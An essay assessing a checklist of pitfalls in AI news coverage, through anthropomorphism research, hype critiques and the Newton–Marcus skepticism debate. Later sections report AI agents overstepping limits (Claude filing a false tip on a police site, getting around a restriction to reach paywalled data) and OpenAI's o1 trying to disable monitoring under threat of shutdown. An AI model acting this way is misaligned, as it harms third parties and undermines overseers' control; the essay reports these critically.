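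The choice of questions limits the study's relevance to the checklist even more. Hou and colleagues didn't ask people whether they thought software works without human supervision or might be sentient, the beliefs that worry Kapoor and Narayanan. They did ask about blame, which is relevant to Daniel Leufer's argument that headlines describing AI as an agent leave nobody accountable. The combined results favored no difference in how much people blamed the user, the developer or the AI.

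Hou and colleagues cite similar results from a 2024 experiment by Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and others, in which anthropomorphic descriptions had no overall effect on trust in AI products. Bender and Inie still advise against such language, most recently in a June 2026 issue of the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000.

Readers have good reason to follow Kapoor and Narayanan's advice about wording when the wording is false, as it was for the Bakpax grader, however it affects their opinions. But when a human verb is only shorthand, as when software "reads" handwriting, they would do better to look for missing evidence. Hou and colleagues suspect that the substance of a text affects opinions more than its wording, and most of the other pitfalls concern substance.

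### Testing the checklist itself

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether using the checklist improves reporting. Researchers could give several dozen journalists the same press release and research paper, give half of them the checklist, and ask experts who don't know who received it to look for factual errors in the stories. Counting pitfalls would be a poor measure, because journalists could avoid the words on the list and still get the facts wrong.

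A test of the checklist on readers would need accurate articles as well as misleading ones. If all the articles were misleading, someone who had learned from the checklist to distrust everything written about AI would do very well.

### Whether accuracy is the main issue

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), researchers at the University of Michigan, argue in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that hype does harm by entrenching AI, rather than by giving people false beliefs, the problem discussed so far. They say hype concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, spreads the technology rapidly and leaves the public with no say over where it goes. Instead of literacy, they call for contestation, which means undermining the legitimacy of the people who spread hype and building enough collective power to pursue other futures for AI.

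Their abstract criticizes "dominant accounts" of hype without naming Kapoor and Narayanan. But a checklist that teaches people to recognize misleading claims is the kind of remedy they consider inadequate. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer make a similar complaint about critics who concentrate on deflating hype or calling AI snake oil.

Grading software illustrates the disagreement. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the Times exaggerated what Bakpax could do. *Resisting AI Solutionism through Workplace Collective Action* (2025), which Chowdhary and Zhang wrote with other workers at Michigan, mentions a "GraderGPT" the university was developing in-house. The workers see AI as the administration's answer to labor disputes, and say that it also pushes faculty to break strikes. An accurate article about GraderGPT's error rate would not address their complaint, since software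 that graded well might even be more useful against a strike.

Magalhães and Smit's findings give the objection some support, since they suggest that newspapers can avoid hype and still help the industry by treating AI as inevitable.

The best reply is that people need accurate information to contest AI. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how institutions whose use of AI is challenged often begin by denying harm or obscuring who is responsible. Challengers therefore have to document what the systems do and who is behind them. Researchers and journalists exposed how poorly Epic's sepsis tool worked and so damaged its legitimacy, which is close to what Chowdhary, Zhang and Green want critics to do.

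Several pitfalls are already about power. Pitfall 11 concerns who gets to speak, pitfall 16 (Downplaying human labor) whose work the story leaves out, and pitfall 18 (The fallacy of inscrutability) who should answer for a system's failures. Literacy can also mean more than technical knowledge. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, want it to include resisting the assumptions built into AI systems and helping to govern them.

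Still, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green have identified a real gap. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* warns that critics who stick to technical debates risk arguing on terms that suit the institution. If a city defends a crime-prediction program by pointing to its accuracy, and critics dispute only the accuracy, they will have no argument left once the program improves. None of the eighteen pitfalls covers failing to ask who decided to buy the program or whether the people it affects could refuse it.

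## Does skepticism about hype hide what AI can do?

Kapoor and Narayanan list the New York Times' forecast that chatbots would become "truly conversational" under pitfall 7 (Unjustified claims about future progress). Of the checklist's examples, this one has aged worst, because the main forecast was right. The Times writer also expected chatbots to learn people's habits and develop "personalities of their own", which is harder to judge.

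In the checklist's defense, the writer gave no evidence, and the forecast was too vague to be proven wrong. The writer predicted that chatbots would "eventually" improve, and could have said the same if they had still been clumsy in 2030.

This defense is fair, but it wouldn't have helped a reader in 2022 who wanted to know whether chatbots were about to get much better. OpenAI's release of GPT-3 two years earlier was good reason to think they were. Kapoor and Narayanan's entry doesn't mention GPT-3, and a reader could easily take "unjustified" to mean "unlikely".

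The checklist also has no pitfall for understating AI. A reporter who wrote in 2022 that chatbots would never hold a real conversation would have had just as little evidence and would have been wrong. Pitfall 8 (False claims about progress) could be stretched to cover such a claim, but almost all of the examples in the PDF exaggerate what AI can do. The exception is the WIRED article under pitfall 18 (The fallacy of inscrutability), whose writer was too pessimistic about whether lenders could use AI lawfully. Someone who relied on the list alone would miss most claims that understate AI.

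Nobody appears to have published a point-by-point critique of the checklist. The best way to test the objection is to see how well the pitfalls apply to AI far more capable than the software of 2022.

### Comparisons that hold up

Kapoor and Narayanan call comparing AI with electricity or the industrial revolution "a great marketing tactic" under pitfall 6 (Uncritical comparison with historical transformations). They now make both comparisons. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) described AI as "a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution" and used electricity to explain how AI will affect the economy.

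Pitfall 6 covers only uncritical comparisons, so this isn't a contradiction. Sam Altman's comparison in the Financial Times was about how much AI would matter. Narayanan uses electricity to argue that economic effects take time, since discovering the principles of electromagnetism was only the first of several steps toward them. The remark about the industrial revolution is harder to defend. It came from one of the checklist's authors, but a newspaper that printed it without supporting evidence would still commit pitfall 6.

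Pitfall 4 (Comparison with human skills) has a similar problem. Kapoor and Narayanan object to such comparisons because they hide "the fact that AI tools only work in a narrow range of settings". That described diagnostic software reasonably well in 2019, but it describes today's general-purpose models poorly. Some comparisons with people are also now well designed.

Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), for example, reports a contest that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. A reporter can state who competed, what they forecast and how far apart they finished. The contest also tests the whole task of forecasting, whereas reading a scan is only part of making a diagnosis.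 The result still doesn't show that a bot could do the rest of an analyst's job, or how well bots outside the top ten forecast.

### A false tip to the police

Pitfall 1 (Attributing agency to AI) needs more revision. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an error even to imply that AI systems may soon act without human supervision. A reporter who correctly warned in 2022 that software would soon fill in forms on real websites unsupervised would have broken this rule.

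Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes such a case. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the site's records, labeled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

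"Claude submits a false tip" is the clearest short description of what happened, even though it attributes an action to software. "Anthropic sends a false tip" would suggest that an employee did it. The CBS News headline, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), is more roundabout and no more accurate. A reporter would go too far by writing that Claude lied to the police or wanted to help, since nothing in the story supports either claim.

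Kapoor and Narayanan's underlying worry that such wording hides the people responsible still applies. A good story about an AI agent should explain who set it to work, what they told it to do and who could have stopped it. The AP story covers the first two and quotes the police, who said technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information.

The other pitfalls are useful here too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of model misbehavior, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". That is an invested source's judgment. The police in Philadelphia could look at their own records, but outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's claim because it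 doesn't name the organizations involved.

Anthropic also calls most of this behavior "persistence", which is usually a virtue in a person. The AP put the word in quotation marks and explained that it meant working around a restriction instead of stopping. That is a good way to avoid pitfall 12 (Repeating or re-using PR terms and statements).

### Who found the enzyme?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared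 with Claude.

Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

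The checklist helps a reader ask the right questions here. With pitfall 1 in mind, a reader would ask how much the agents did without help, and with pitfall 16 (Downplaying human labor), whose work went into the search. A reader would also want to hear from someone outside Anthropic, because of pitfall 11 (Treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral parties). Mestre isn't neutral either, because the dispute is partly about credit.

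A reader can ask all of these questions without doubting that the agents found something. Mestre's complaint is evidence that they did, because a finding that matches a specialist team's independent work is probably real.

### Casey Newton and the skeptics

The technology journalist Casey Newton made a much broader charge in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024. Newton divides AI's critics into people who think AI "is fake and sucks" and people, including himself, who think it is "real and dangerous". The essay does not mention Kapoor, Narayanan or their checklist.

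Newton says the first camp dwells on what the models get wrong and expects the industry to collapse. Newton associates this view with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, who made fun of GPT-2's arithmetic and GPT-3's reasoning. GPT-4 then answered Marcus's prompts correctly. Newton thinks skeptics are "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while its builders raise the ceiling, and that people who expect AI to go away won't prepare for the harm it can do. As an example, Newton quotes Amazon's security chief, who said attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day in six or seven months.

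Newton's evidence that AI is real would do poorly against the checklist. He cites the number of people using ChatGPT, the amount that technology companies planned to spend, and a list of things AI did in 2024, including a bank's claim that it had halved its customers' losses from scams. Popularity and investment are weak evidence that a product works. Marcus adds in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that some of the items on the list probably came from specialized systems, although Newton had set out to defend generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT.

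Marcus also argues that AI can be both fake and dangerous. A program that has no grasp of facts and makes things up can still produce propaganda or help aim a weapon. Marcus expects AI to match human intelligence one day, though not soon and not through language models alone. He suspects that developers had trained GPT-4 on the published examples of the prompts it got right, and says that models still fail on slight variations.

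The technology writer Edward Ongweso Jr. thinks "real or fake" is the wrong thing to argue about. In *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, Ongweso (2024) complains that this argument leaves out money, politics and technical detail "in favor of press releases and product launches". In his view, Newton can't explain which employers are bringing in these products or why. *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, by Marcus, quotes Ongweso calling the result "indistinguishable from corporate copy", which is roughly an accusation of pitfall 12.

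David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, gives the most useful reply for readers of the news. His *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* argues that generative AI is dangerous because it doesn't work as advertised, and tells the story of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire for the police. In 2012 The New York Times wrote about the privacy questions ShotSpotter raised and took for granted that it worked. In 2024 the Times reported on an audit that found the system was wasting New York officers' time. By then, police departments had spent millions on it.

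The 2012 article discussed a limitation, so a reader quickly checking for pitfall 13 (No discussion of potential limitations) would not have flagged it. But poor testing is the first limitation Kapoor and Narayanan say to look for, and ShotSpotter is a good example of why.

Karpf grants Newton's point that skeptics have been slow to admit how fast AI was improving. But boosters have been wrong too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. The more money and power there is behind a bad forecast, the less willing Karpf is to forgive it.

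Newton has turned out to be closer to the truth about the pace of progress. Marcus argued in December 2024 that gains had shrunk since 2022, citing one benchmark on which Google's Gemini rose from 34.3 to 35.1 between two versions. Karpf agreed with him on this point. Since then bots have caught up with professional forecasters, and even Narayanan says that AI's abilities in programming and AI research are "advancing very rapidly". Marcus mainly doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to sustain improvement, and never predicted that it would stop. But a reader who concluded from these essays that AI had nearly peaked would have been badly misled.

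Newton is less convincing when he argues that skepticism is comforting, because someone can underrate a technology and still foresee its harms. Marcus says that he warned in 2022 that chatbots would lead to deaths, such as suicides, and that the first came a year later.

Newton also treats a varied group of skeptics as a single camp. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, the educator Benjamin Riley sorts skeptics into eight groups and places Marcus in several of them. Only one group, a "neo-Luddite wing" of journalists and bloggers, comes close to Newton's description. Riley puts Narayanan and Kapoor in a moderate "Princeton School" and writes of its members, "They like AI!" Emily Bender, whose work the checklist draws on, belongs to another group, which is more concerned with technology as a tool of oppression. Marcus's record as a forecaster therefore has little bearing on whether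 the eighteen pitfalls are sound.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan think now

"We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan said in Seoul. He and Kapoor have called AI a normal technology since April 2025, meaning that even a transformative technology spreads only as fast as people and organizations can change. They don't mean that AI is mundane, like a hammer or a toothbrush. Narayanan adds the caveat that some future break, such as AI that improves itself, could make the past a poor guide.

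Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took this further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they announced STABL, a nonprofit research organization. They sort responses to AI by whether people take seriously its potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They say many AI chief executives see only the potential. People at the other extreme treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

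Kapoor and colleagues want to take both AI's potential and its limits seriously. In medicine, an enthusiast may claim that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a critic may reply that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. They agree with the critic, but think the next question should be how to make the trials faster. This is similar to Newton's complaint about people who find a limit and stop there.

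Kapoor and Narayanan still look for AI's limits, but they now test for them. When they had leading AI agents write research papers on AI, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers, and they concluded that agents can't yet do open-ended research. They plan to repeat the test with better models. Readers can see what evidence supports this claim and what would overturn it, unlike the checklist's remark about a "narrow range of settings". The PDF lists no revision after its publication day, so the remark still appears there without a date or test.

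Audrey Watters, a longtime critic of education technology, makes the opposite objection, that the word "normal" concedes too much. Her worry is understandable because people expect to adapt to a normal technology and may forget that they can refuse it. Kapoor and colleagues do little to ease it by citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example of obstructing progress. But their thesis is about how fast AI will spread, and a school could accept that thesis in full and still decline to buy a grading program.

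### Warnings of extinction

Kapoor and Narayanan end their 2022 post by complaining that talk of extinction overshadows present harms. One reader, commenting on the post at AI as Normal Technology, wondered whether some of the alarm was an attempt to "hype up AI Risk".

By autumn 2026 the question had become political. On 14 September, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In November, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026).

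There is a good case that such stories are hype. The employees have a vested interest, and describing a model as too powerful to release makes it sound very good. Karpf thinks that Altman's grandest promises exist to bring in money, and a frightening forecast could do that too. Quoting a critic may not help. According to Kapoor and colleagues, some of the industry's strongest critics share the chief executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. An article that quotes both an executive and such a critic may look balanced without testing the belief they share.

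The warnings are more newsworthy when they come from insiders with something to lose. Employees who call their company's products unsafe may delay its next release, and the public would want to hear about a real danger in time to act. A reporter can cover the warnings without believing the worst forecasts. Marcus, who doubted that language models would get much better, wrote in 2024 that even a 5 percent chance that he was wrong was reason to prepare immediately.

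Kapoor and Narayanan also give no evidence that coverage of future risks crowds out coverage of present ones. Some stories are about both. The false tip in Philadelphia, for example, added junk to a police site about real murders and showed that a leading AI company could lose track of what its agent was doing.

The checklist can help with these stories if readers apply it to alarming claims as well as flattering ones. Newton's essay is a good example. OpenAI had reported that its o1 model tried to disable the monitoring 5 percent of the time when it was led to believe that it was being watched and would be shut down for pursuing its goal. Newton included those conditions with the figure, and added that OpenAI had more or less given the model free rein to be devious. Without the conditions, the 5 percent would have been as hard to interpret as Bloomberg's "90% accuracy".
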